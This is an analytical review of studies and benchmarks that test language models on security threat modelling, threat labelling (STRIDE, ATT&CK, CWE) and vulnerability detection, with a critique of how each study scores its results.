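A rule engine lists the same threats every time for the same diagram, settings and rule library. This matters most when a system changes. Suppose a team updates its online shop, runs the tool again and finds that a threat has disappeared from the list. If the tool is a rule engine, the diagram, the settings or the library must have changed, whereas a language model may have omitted the threat by chance.

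A small invented example shows how quickly chance differences add up. If a model lists a certain threat in 80% of its runs, the probability that two runs disagree about it is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

With 20 such threats, two runs on an unchanged design would differ on about six of them. Repeating the run helps find more threats, since the chance of missing a given threat in all three of three independent runs is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but someone then has to merge the lists and remove duplicates. Lowering a model's randomness setting makes its answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical ones. Wimbauer and colleagues call their threat models repeatable because the program captures the system's state in a fixed way. That makes the input repeatable, but the model's answer can still vary.

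Threats generated by rules can also be traced. In IriusRisk, an engineer who disagrees with a threat can find the rule that produced it, check its condition, and correct the rule or the diagram. If a threat is missing, either no rule covers it or a setting has excluded it. A language model can give a reason for each threat, and the reason may be good, but it isn't a record of how the model arrived at the threat. It is even harder to establish why a model left a threat out.

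The third advantage is confidentiality. A system's design, with a list of its weak points, is valuable to an attacker, and some organisations may not be allowed to share it. ThreMoLIA sent its diagrams to GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers. VerSprite's *Threat Modeling Tools Compared for 2026* lists the Microsoft tool as a desktop program, so a team can analyse a drawing on its own computer. The advantage comes from running the software locally, so an organisation can also get it by running an open model such as Mistral NeMo itself, but not by using a rule-based product on its vendor's servers.

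Fixed checks can give a language model some of the repeatability of rules. ThreatForest runs the model's output through several such checks, one of which rejects any threat that doesn't refer to a component found in the code. This can catch an invented component, but not a missing threat. Fixed rules also miss threats, and they miss the same ones each time. On an unchanged VulnBank diagram, the Microsoft tool would miss the same ten AI flaws on every run until someone added rules for them.

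## Finding threats in a design: language models and human experts

A language model that covers more flaws than a rule library may still be worse than an experienced engineer. Adamov and colleagues say that researchers have usually judged threat-modelling methods by comparing them with people, but they instead scored ThreMoLIA against known flaws. Two studies from 2025 compare language models with human threat modellers. The models did badly in one, while the best model in the other scored 98.7% on one measure.

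### Two biometric systems

The poor result comes from the benchmark by Mollaeefar and colleagues, which Adamov and colleagues cite under the name of Van Landuyt. In it, six language-model tools produced 56 threat models for two complex applications with biometric authentication, which identifies people by physical features such as their faces. The threats somewhat resembled those people had written, but the tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak on expert-level threats.

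The weakness on expert-level threats matters more than the average because a company that asks an expert to review a design is paying to find the threats a novice would miss. In a face recognition system, for instance, a novice will probably think of somebody holding a photograph up to the camera. It takes more experience to ask who is allowed to enrol a new face, and whether an attacker could swap one user's stored face data for another's. A tool that finds only the threats a novice would find saves the expert some writing but can't replace the review.

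The scoring method may exaggerate the gap. Mollaeefar and colleagues matched threats by sentence similarity, and experts tend to write specific sentences. A human reader might accept a model's more general wording as the same threat even if the similarity score is too low to count as a match. Shared vocabulary can also produce false matches, and without a human check it is hard to say whether these are more common than missed matches.

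Mollaeefar and colleagues also found that the prompt affected a tool's performance about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model. The prompting methods included giving the model worked examples, supplying background knowledge before the task and assigning it a role. Two products that run on the same model can therefore perform quite differently.

### A hundred cloud designs

Munshi and colleagues published the much higher scores in May 2025. Their benchmark, ACSE-Eval, has 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, AWS, ranging from simple web applications to systems spread over several regions. Some designs are secure, and others contain deliberate mistakes, such as publicly readable storage or missing logs.

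A security engineer drafted each design with an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a software engineer reviewed it and sent it back if it had problems. Two more security engineers then wrote the threat model. After that, another Claude agent turned the design into code that creates the system's servers, databases and networks, and the team deployed this code in a test environment and corrected it until it worked. Experts spent more than 2,500 hours on the dataset, and running all the models on it cost about $500.

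Munshi and colleagues gave the models the code, either alone or with a short program that draws the architecture diagram, and told them to act as an expert in cloud security. The researchers ran every test three times, both without worked examples and with three examples picked at random from the dataset. The table gives recall when the models had both the code and the diagram program. The first figure in each cell is the score without examples, and the second is the score with three.

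| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% → 98.7% | 88.1% → 90.0% | 42.8% → 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% → 92.9% | 89.1% → 85.1% | 46.9% → 47.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.8% → 95.7% | 68.4% → 74.8% | 38.5% → 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7% → 88.8% | 70.2% → 71.8% | 38.9% → 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% → 84.2% | 41.6% → 62.4% | 19.1% → 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.6% → 19.6% | 40.5% → 15.4% | 19.3% → 8.2% |

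Munshi and colleagues describe the matching only briefly. They attribute some of the low ATT&CK scores to difficulty classifying the codes, so a match probably means the model gave the same category or code as the experts.

If so, chance alone can produce a high score where there are few categories. Suppose a program ignores the design and picks *k* different categories at random from a classification with *N*. Each category in the reference has a probability of *k*/*N* of being among them, so

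expected recall = *k* / *N*.

A program that picks four of the six STRIDE threat types at random will score 67% on average, about what GPT-4o scored without examples. A program that lists all six will score 100%. Ten random picks from a catalogue of 200 attack techniques would score only 5% on average, so GPT-4.1's 49.9% on ATT&CK is better evidence of skill than its 98.7% on STRIDE.

Random picking is a weak baseline, however. A stronger one would be a fixed list of the techniques that come up most often in cloud systems, written without looking at the design. The 100 reference models contain only 115 distinct threats, so many threats probably recur, and a fixed list might do quite well. Munshi and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't ask a second pair of engineers to model the same designs, so there is no human score to compare with the 49.9%. A second pair might have scored well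 below 100%, because two experts who agree about a danger may still assign it to different ATT&CK techniques.

The worked examples raised GPT-4o's score on the OWASP list by 21 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from seeing which labels the benchmark's experts preferred, which would improve the score without helping the model find threats. The examples made Claude 3.5 Haiku's results worse. Munshi and colleagues report that small models made up more when they had more context. But the similarity of Haiku's sentences to the reference fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, so its answers may have stayed on topic while its labels went wrong. For the stronger models, the choice of classification affected the score far more than the examples did.

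Munshi and colleagues checked how many of the AWS services in the reference threat model each model identified. The best result, again from GPT-4.1, was 56.0%. This was one of the lower scores, even though the task looks easy because the code shows which services the system uses. The models may have covered only a few prominent services, or they may have named services differently from the experts. The first explanation would be more worrying, since a threat with the right category on the wrong component doesn't tell an engineer where to look.

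Another reason for caution is that Claude helped write the designs, so they may suit language models in general, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was left out of the test. A model asked for an architecture tends to produce a typical one, with common services connected in standard ways. Real companies often have systems that several teams built over ten years, which may include a forgotten server that still handles invoices. Human review made the designs sound, but not necessarily as irregular as real systems. Munshi and colleagues also note that their designs are snapshots, while real systems keep changing.

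### Why the results differ

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Matching an expert's sentence about a particular attack is more like naming the right ATT&CK technique than naming one of the six STRIDE categories. The best scores in ACSE-Eval were about 50% on ATT&CK and 39.1% on the weakness catalogue CWE.

In the swapped face data example, a model that writes only that malware might tamper with stored data would get full credit on STRIDE. To match the expert's sentence, it would probably have to mention the swap, which is the detail the engineer needs to know what to fix.

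The reference lists also differ. ACSE-Eval has one joint list for each design, in which obvious threats count as much as obscure ones, while Mollaeefar and colleagues kept separate novice and expert baselines. If a reference list has 20 threats, 15 of them easy and 5 that only an expert would find, a tool that finds only the easy ones has a recall of 75% on the whole list and zero on the expert part. The zero would worry a company that is thinking of doing without its expert.

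The subject probably matters too, because there is far more public writing about AWS and its common mistakes than about the design of biometric systems. This effect can't be separated from the others by comparing the two studies, because their systems, models, prompts and scoring methods all differ. It would help to score the same 56 biometric threat models by STRIDE label, or to compare the ACSE-Eval answers with the experts' threats one by one.

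The results support using a model to check that a review of an ordinary cloud system hasn't skipped a whole kind of threat, but they give little support for letting the model do the review alone. All the models in ACSE-Eval date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models probably score higher, but on STRIDE they could improve only slightly because scores are already close to the maximum.

### People who use a model's advice

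Many teams use a language model and a person together. The model lists possible threats, and the person decides which are real. Some are quick to judge, such as SQL injection on a public web page. For others, the reviewer has to go back to the diagram, the requirements or a catalogue. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, set out to measure which of these materials help.

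Each participant received two scenarios, one about updating a code repository on GitHub and the other about starting an application on Kubernetes. Each scenario came with ten threats, five real and five bogus, and the participant had to pick out the real ones and justify each choice. One group had only the scenario and the threats. The other groups also had a data flow diagram, access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or both. Participants with access to the model received the text of each threat to paste in, and wrote their own requests for help.

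In one of the bogus threats, an attacker without an account or privileges submits code to the repository. The researchers say GitHub's branch protection rules prevent this. Those rules work only if the owner has switched them on, and the assumption printed with the threat is only that the attacker can reach the repository. Unless the scenario itself covered the rules, a careful participant had some reason to hesitate. Four researchers built and checked the answer key, but whether a threat is real often depends on details such as whether these rules are on.

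Mbaka and Tuma tried the design on 41 master's students who had received four and a half hours of training. The first two columns below show the group averages, and the last two are calculated from those averages.

| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 63% |
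| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 67% |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 52% |

Mbaka and Tuma describe the students with the model as performing slightly better. If the groups are weighted equally, these students accepted about two more real threats, but also nearly three more bogus ones. The model's advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats without making them better at telling real ones from bogus ones. Students who had both the diagram and the model made an average of 10.7 correct judgements out of 20, barely more than the 10 expected from guessing.

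This readiness to accept threats could be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where half the threats were real. Suppose a tool lists 100 threats and 20 are real. At the pilot's average acceptance rates, readers would accept about 13 real threats and 26 bogus ones without the model, and about 17 or 18 real threats and 48 bogus ones with it. A team that worries most about missing a threat might accept that, but it would have to do a lot of unnecessary work.

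All 21 students with access to the model took the first advice it gave them. Ten were new to security, nine had attended some lectures and two had hands-on experience. Ten of the 21 agreed that the model was useful in the GitHub scenario, and 14 agreed in the Kubernetes one. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that the model's fabrications, together with the students' trust in it, could explain the extra false positives.

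These averages are uncertain because each group had about ten students. The two groups with the model differed only in whether they had a diagram, yet their averages were 2.7 bogus threats apart, which is as large as the apparent effect of the advice. The groups without a diagram did better at finding real threats. Mbaka and Tuma conclude that there was no major difference, although the *p*-value they report, 0.048, is just under their own threshold of 0.05.

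GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in August 2024, when the plan came out. A current model would probably recognise more of the bogus threats, so accepting its first answer would do less harm. The pilot can't show whether people become less careful as the advice improves.

The full experiment was to recruit professionals through sites such as Upwork and Prolific, after a smaller round in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked. No paper with the professionals' results appears to have come out yet. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 98 students in two countries, which tested diagrams but not a model's advice. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, considered the data flow diagram more useful, but there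 was no significant difference in how well they judged the threats. This suggests that people's opinion of an aid is a poor measure of how much it helps them, which is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys for AI assistants.

Self-assessment is also the weak point of the experiment in *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues, 2025). In May 2025, 23 postgraduates in Ljubljana each chose 15 security requirements for a web application they were developing. A security requirement is a protection the system should have, such as a minimum password length, so the task belongs to the third of the four questions, what to do about the threats. Twelve students could use any language model, and half of them chose ChatGPT. The other eleven worked without one.

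The students then picked the six most important requirements and rated each on eight scales, including cost, technical complexity and the risk of leaving it out. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups on any scale. This is weak evidence about whether the model helped, because nobody assessed the requirements themselves, and students could have rated poor requirements as essential. Fujs and colleagues suggest that the model served mainly to generate requirements, which many of the students lacked the expertise to judge critically.

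Students with more and less professional experience in software development did differ significantly on 5 of the 48 ratings. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce 2.4 such differences on average, and the smallest *p*-value, 0.003, would not be significant after the standard correction for 48 tests. That *p*-value was for the perceived risk of leaving out one of the lower-priority requirements. The median rating was the same for students with no experience and those with at least two years, but lower for those with one year. The experiment is too small to show that experience affects the ratings or that access to a model has no effect on them.

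Evidence from a related task fits the pilot better. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people working with a language model on phishing and intrusion detection, reported a risk of over-reliance, particularly among users who doubted their own knowledge and fell back on the model's suggestions. One participant wanted the model to ask questions too, because information flowed only one way. Human experts normally spend much of a design review asking such questions.

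### Shostack's case against unread advice

In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that a language model's confident tone makes its output persuasive, because people tend to assume that nobody would sound so sure without good reason. Shostack also finds the output tedious, and bored readers don't check carefully. Even an attentive reader needs some skill in threat modelling to judge the result, and people who lack that skill are the most likely to use a chatbot for the job.

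The students in the pilot accepted the first answer they got, which gives some support to Shostack's argument about trust. The pilot didn't test boredom. Other parts of his case rest more on intuition. He doubts that the patterns a model picks up from text are the ones an experienced person recognises in a design, and he expects a "language model" to be worse at this work than a "concept model" would be. But he says his intuition would not have predicted everything models can already do.

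Another objection is that scores on benchmarks such as ACSE-Eval, which Shostack estimates took at least a person-year of work, may be a weaker guide to a model's other work than to a person's. He cites *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a paper about models that answer test questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in ways no human would. A person who assigns a threat to the right STRIDE category has usually understood it, but a model may be able to choose the right label without that understanding. Shostack thinks this problem applies to threat modelling, though he admits he doesn't know what it implies for how people and models should divide the work.

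Shostack's May 2026 post *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, also on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives as an example a model's review of a small web application, taken from a Tom's Hardware article. He attributes the review to Claude, but the article was about GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which model wrote it. The review starts with a list of assets at risk, followed by likely attackers. Shostack calls this a bad threat model, "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". The asset list mixes things worth protecting, such as the user database, with attack methods and the consequences of an attack. A team can't easily turn such a list into work or tell from it what is missing.

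The criticism of the list is sound, but the example is a weak test of threat modelling because the request was mainly for a security review of code. The answer also identified several specific weaknesses that Shostack doesn't dispute, including passwords stored as plain text and SQL injection. His complaint that the review began with assets and attackers instead of the four questions partly reflects his preference for the method he teaches. He advertises his training courses in the post, and in the earlier one he recommends IriusRisk's AI products, among others, and discloses that he is on the company's advisory board.

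Shostack thinks a language model might make products more secure than they would be with no threat modelling, or with threat modelling by untrained people. He expects much better analysis from carefully tested prompts than from casual chatting, partly because small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's answer. He also sees some value in the conversation itself, which can hold people's attention better than a report.

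Neither benchmark tests Shostack's concession. Mollaeefar and colleagues come closest with their novice baselines, but those novices did model the threats, which many small teams never do. For such a team, a list that resembles a novice's may be an improvement, provided somebody reads it and fixes something. Verreydt and colleagues say that a useful description should be actionable, motivated and specific to the system. These criteria matter more than recall here, because the team has no expert to turn a vague threat into a task. To test Shostack's idea, researchers would have to give the model to some teams without security staff and not to others, and then count the design flaws left in the finished products.

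## General models and models trained on security material

A team without a security expert might hope to get better results from a model with extra training on security texts. Several such models exist, and most are small and free to download, unlike the security versions that some leading AI companies offer only to approved users. Researchers have tested these models mainly on labelling, which means choosing the right category for a threat or a known flaw. Labels are easier to score than a list of threats, but labelling is a smaller part of threat modelling than producing that list.

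### Five general models and six 5G threats

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, May 2025) tested five general models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. Each model received the names of six threats to 5G networks and had to assign each threat to one or more STRIDE categories. The study used four prompting methods, with or without four worked examples and with or without an internet search. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither aid to 71% with both. The best model averaged 72% across the four methods.

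These scores are less impressive than they look. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the reference answer is "yes" for only 14 of them. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have an accuracy of 22/36, or 61%. F1 has a similar weakness. A program that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 14/36, so

F1 = 2 × 14 / (36 + 14) = 56%.

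The five models averaged 52% with neither aid.

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy describe three kinds of problem, one of which is taking the wrong point of view. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the AMF, the part of a 5G network that phones register with. All five models labelled this as spoofing under every prompting method, but the only reference label is information disclosure, which reflects the point of view of the user whose identity leaks. The models' answer is easy to defend, since spoofing means impersonation. The reference labels came from the researchers' own earlier work, and the researchers acknowledge that other classifications may be possible.

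Models also missed secondary threats. For eavesdropping on the F1 interface, a link inside the 5G radio network, nearly all the answers listed only information disclosure. The reference also lists spoofing and tampering, because an attacker could use the captured traffic for further attacks. Missing these threats is more serious than the first error, because a team that considers only information disclosure might encrypt the link but forget to protect it against replayed messages.

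The third problem is that the models are sensitive to the prompt. In a "bidding down" attack, a malicious base station makes the network use weaker security when a phone moves between stations. Models often mislabelled this threat when they had neither aid, but all five got it completely right once they had the worked examples. However, one of those examples was a bidding-down attack on another interface with the same labels, so the models may have copied the answer.

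### Eight smaller models on the same threats

The 2025 paper recommended further training on telecommunications data. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested whether such training helps. It used four general Llama models from Meta (one with 1 billion parameters, one with 3 billion and two with 8 billion) and four adapted models. Three of the adapted models had further training on telecommunications texts. The fourth was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco made by training Llama-3.1-8B on security texts.

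The researchers tried the prompts with and without the four worked examples. Five of the models have a chat template, the formatting that separates instructions from the user's request, and the researchers also tested these models without it. They generated answers both by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, and by sampling, in which it picks with some randomness. Greedy decoding needs only one run. For sampling, they ran each prompt ten times and kept the labels that appeared in at least half the runs. They tested 52 configurations in all.

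Some answers contained no usable label. One stated that spoofing is a denial-of-service threat, and another classified one phone identifier as a threat and a second as a vulnerability. No model ever answered that it was unsure. Pourhanifeh and colleagues left invalid answers out of the ordinary F1 and then applied a penalty:

penalised F1 = F1 × (1 − share of invalid answers).

The penalty for invalid answers matters a lot for small models. The smallest telecommunications model had the highest ordinary F1 of all, 75%, in one greedy configuration. But four of its six answers were invalid, so its penalised score was 25%.

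The fairest test of security training is the comparison between Foundation-Sec and the general Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their penalised F1.

| Prompt | General, greedy | Security, greedy | General, sampling | Security, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, no examples | 53.8% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Template and examples | 55.6% | 62.9% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| No template, no examples | 48.8% | 48.0% | 43.4% | 48.0% |
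| Examples, no template | 68.8% | 49.0% | 64.7% | 37.8% |

The general model and the security model each score higher in four of the eight comparisons. The general model has the highest score in the study, 68.8%. With the chat template, which is how people normally use these models, the security model leads by an average of 2.7 points, but changing a single label can move F1 by that much. The security model's worst result, 37.8%, was mostly due to invalid answers, which made up 42% of the total. Before the penalty for invalid answers, its F1 was 64.9%, about the same as the general model's.

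The telecommunications models did worse. They have no chat template, and against general models of the same size that also ran without one, they won only 3 of 12 comparisons, all at 3 billion parameters. The cause may be instruction training rather than the telecommunications texts, since the makers of these models also did their own instruction training and Meta's may have been better.

Larger models generally scored higher, but not consistently. Under greedy decoding, the two groups of 8-billion-parameter models averaged 54.6% and 49.6%, the 3-billion group 36.1%, and the 1-billion group 39.4%. Part of the smallest general model's score came from selecting nearly every label. In one configuration, it selected 29 of 30 possible labels and got an F1 of 62% before the penalty.

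Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that neither adapting a model to security nor using a larger one reliably improves performance. Their results support a harsher conclusion, because only 8 of the 52 configurations beat the 56% that a program would score by choosing all six labels every time. All eight used 8-billion-parameter models with worked examples, and six used general models.

The task was also easier than in 2025, because the models now received a description of each threat. For three of the six threats, the description practically contains the correct labels. The eavesdropping description, for example, mentions information disclosure, spoofing and tampering. Six threats are too few to rule out a modest benefit from security training, and the models are tiny by late-2026 standards. A current frontier model would probably do better, but there seems to be no published test of one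 on these six threats.

### Linking known flaws to attack techniques

A specially trained model appears to do much better than a general one in *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, April 2026), a course project from the University of Ottawa. *SMSI* describes a program that starts from a system's design, looks up known vulnerabilities in its components, and links each one to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. For the linking step, Radaideh and Khreis trained SecureBERT+, a small language model for security text, to choose among 105 techniques. It reached a micro F1 of 0.757. Gemma-4 26B, a general model with no training for the task, had a weighted F1 of 0.411 on one set of vulnerabilities and 0.282 on another.

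Micro F1 calculates one score from the pooled correct matches, false alarms and misses for all techniques. Weighted F1 averages the scores for each technique, giving more weight to techniques with more real cases. Macro F1 averages the same scores but weights every technique equally. In an invented example, a common technique has 90 real cases and a rare one has 10. Two programs each find 81 of the common cases, with 9 false alarms. Program A never suggests the rare technique, while program B finds 5 of the 10 rare cases but raises 45 false alarms.

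| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, common technique | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1, rare technique | 0 | 0.17 |
| Micro F1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Program A scores higher than program B on micro F1 but lower on the other two measures. *SMSI* compares one program's micro F1 with the other's weighted F1. Because the ranking depends on the measure, this comparison can't establish which program is better.

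In *SMSI*, the general model has a slightly higher macro score than SecureBERT+, 0.405 to 0.383. SecureBERT+ scored zero on more than ten techniques that had few training examples, and Radaideh and Khreis suggest using the general model for rare techniques. The comparison is shaky because the two models had different test sets. SecureBERT+'s cut-off for accepting a label was also tuned on its own test set, which tends to raise the score.

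The labels are a bigger problem. Most of SecureBERT+'s labels came from a chain of published tables, which link a vulnerability's CWE class to attack patterns and those patterns to ATT&CK techniques. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, July 2026) found that this chain attached one technique, which involves planting a program where the system will run it by mistake, to 53% of the labelled vulnerabilities from 2024. The chain also linked a cross-site scripting flaw to "Obfuscated Files or Information", an unrelated technique. A classifier can score well on such labels by learning the tables. Two of the techniques on which SecureBERT+ did best, T1574 and T1027, are among those the paper gives as examples of these errors.

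Their own experiment is a much fairer comparison. They trained RoBERTa, a small model for general English, on 1,086 vulnerabilities that MITRE's analysts had labelled by hand. On a test set of 121 others, it had a micro F1 of 0.407, against 0.392 for Qwen3.5-122B, a general model with no training for the task. The scores are practically tied, but both models are general ones, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining on security texts helps.

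However, the small classifier can run on an ordinary processor, while the large model took about 1.4 minutes per vulnerability on a server with two high-end graphics processors. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, where both researchers work, already uses the classifier on its public vulnerability website, with a warning that no analyst has checked the suggestions.

More expert labels kept improving the classifier, but adding 984 vulnerabilities labelled by the large model, Qwen, lowered macro F1 from 0.177 to 0.151 because the classifier got worse at rare techniques. A team can't replace expert labels with a general model's labels, at least not if the model agrees with the experts as seldom as Qwen did.

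### When special training pays

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents results from Cisco's own tests, which include the same two models as the 5G study and a newer security model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Newer Cisco model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
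| Assign a known flaw to a CWE class | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| The same, with recent flaws | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Name the ATT&CK techniques in a text (F1) | 13.2% | 35.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 33.5% | 36.4% | 41.1% | 64.3% |

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct beats its general counterpart by 17 points at assigning CWE classes, although it had no reliable advantage on the 5G threats. This is probably because CWE classification has more public examples. Public databases hold a huge number of vulnerability records, many already labelled with a CWE class, and the US national database added about 44,000 records in 2025. There are few public examples of 5G threats with STRIDE labels, and experts may disagree about the labels.

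The newer Cisco model scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on CWE classes, though its lead nearly disappears on recent flaws. It scores well below GPT-5 on the last two tasks. A small security model can therefore match a much larger general one at a narrow job with fixed answers, but not on questions that require combining several facts.

Even the CWE scores depend on the scoring program. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 audit of eight security benchmarks, including the source of Cisco's first CWE test. Under that benchmark's original procedure, the program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so Gemma-4 scores 100% if the unreadable answers are ignored and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong. With a more consistent procedure, it scored 70.9%. The same change lowered all four security-trained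 models by three to seven places in the ranking on a test of general security knowledge, but none of them dropped in the ranking on the benchmark that includes the CWE task.

Training on security texts can also help or hurt depending on the wording of the material. *SMSI* tested MiniLM, a small general model that compares sentences, and it put a correct ATT&CK technique in its top ten for 57.8% of 45 vulnerabilities. An untuned SecureBERT did so for 8.9%. When the task was to match techniques to recommended security controls, SecureBERT scored 79.8% and MiniLM 27.7%. Radaideh and Khreis think this is because techniques and controls are both described in formal security language, whereas vulnerability descriptions are full of product jargon.

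Two other results from 2026 also suggest that specialised training helps with tasks that use fixed labels. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), Llama models scored only 0.23 to 0.30 at rating how serious a threat was, and needed further training on the task to do better. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) report that their own company's security-trained model achieved an F1 of 0.873 at labelling code as vulnerable or safe, against 0.833 for the best general model.

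General models from 2026 can nevertheless be good at labelling without special training. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), GPT-5.5 read 45 logs of what malicious programs did on an isolated test computer. It found 201 of the 254 ATT&CK techniques in the reference and suggested 102 wrong ones, for a recall of 79% and a precision of 66%. Fixed rules raised far more false alarms and missed techniques that GPT-5.5 found. These scores aren't comparable with those for vulnerabilities, because a log records what an attacker's program did, while a vulnerability record describes a flaw that someone might use.

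None of these studies tested a security-trained model on listing the threats to a design. Security training may help less with that task, because a design has no fixed set of correct answers and good training examples are expensive, as the work on ACSE-Eval showed. Listing threats also requires working out how a system's parts affect one another, which is closer to the multi-step questions on which GPT-5 led by 23 points. Until somebody tests this directly, a team has little reason to choose a small security model over a strong general one for writing its threat model. A small classifier makes more sense for attaching catalogue codes to thousands of known flaws, especially if the team can't send their details to an outside service.

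## Benchmarks for finding flaws in code

Labelling tests start from a flaw that somebody has already found. To measure how well models find flaws themselves, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. "Vulnerability detection" can mean either saying whether thirty lines of code contain a flaw or producing an input that crashes a program of several hundred thousand lines, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

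| The model receives | It must produce | The grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| One function | A verdict: vulnerable or safe | The label in the dataset |
| A whole project and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Whether the program crashes before the repair but not after it |
| A whole project | Any flaw, usually with an input that triggers it | Whether the program crashes |
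| A system running in a test environment | A secret text that only a successful attacker can read | Whether the text is correct |

### Verdicts on one function

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions meant to make the first of these tasks more realistic. Earlier collections often labelled a function as vulnerable because a security fix had changed it. But a programmer who fixes a flaw may also tidy up harmless functions nearby, which would then be labelled vulnerable too, and a model can lose points for correctly calling them safe. PrimeVul has more accurate labels, and its mix of vulnerable and safe functions is closer to that of real software.

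Its main score, which also accounts for false alarms, is the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the safe ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 functions, of which 1,000 are vulnerable, and a model finds 600 of those. At the 0.5% limit, it raises at most 495 false alarms, so more than half of its reports are correct. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe functions, it would raise 9,900 false alarms, and only about one report in 18 would be correct.

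The first results were poor. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) calls low F1 scores the major issue with results on PrimeVul and a similar dataset, DiverseVul, and suggests that a yes-or-no verdict may be too simple. One reason is that whether a function is flawed often depends on code outside it. In the online shop, a function that puts text into a database command is harmless if every part of the program that calls it has already made the text safe, but a model that sees only the function has to guess whether that has happened. *SecCodePRM* (2026) found that general models still had trouble with incomplete code on another benchmark, SVEN, where GPT-oss-120B was fairly precise but missed many flaws.

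A high score on PrimeVul would therefore show that a model can recognise suspicious code without raising too many false alarms, but not that it can follow data through a whole project. Anthropic no longer relies on such verdicts in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The cards from June and September 2026 describe tests of agents on complete programs.

### Reproducing a known flaw

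*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The agent receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines.

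The grader runs the input on the program as it was before and after the repair. To pass, the input must crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. An input that triggers a different flaw will usually crash both versions and so fail.

| Model | Published | Intended flaw | Any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no extended reasoning | 2025 | 17.9% | |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, 300 tasks only | 2025 | 22.0% | |
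| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 51% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 67% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 78.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% | 99.4% |

The scores for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. The last three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners may use. The last column shows how much the grading rule matters. In 15.6% of the tasks (about 235), Mythos 5 crashed the program but failed to reproduce the intended flaw. A grader that accepted any crash would have counted these as successes, and the benchmark would have looked saturated.

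Some of those rejected crashes may still be valuable. In the 2025 tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed repaired programs. Wang and colleagues examined them and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs.

A model with a high CyberGym score can reproduce a flaw in a large codebase from a correct description, which is useful to a team with a backlog of vague bug reports. Finding the flaw without the description is much harder. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. The benchmark covers only memory errors that a fuzzer had already found, mostly in C and C++, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find the flaws that fuzzers miss.

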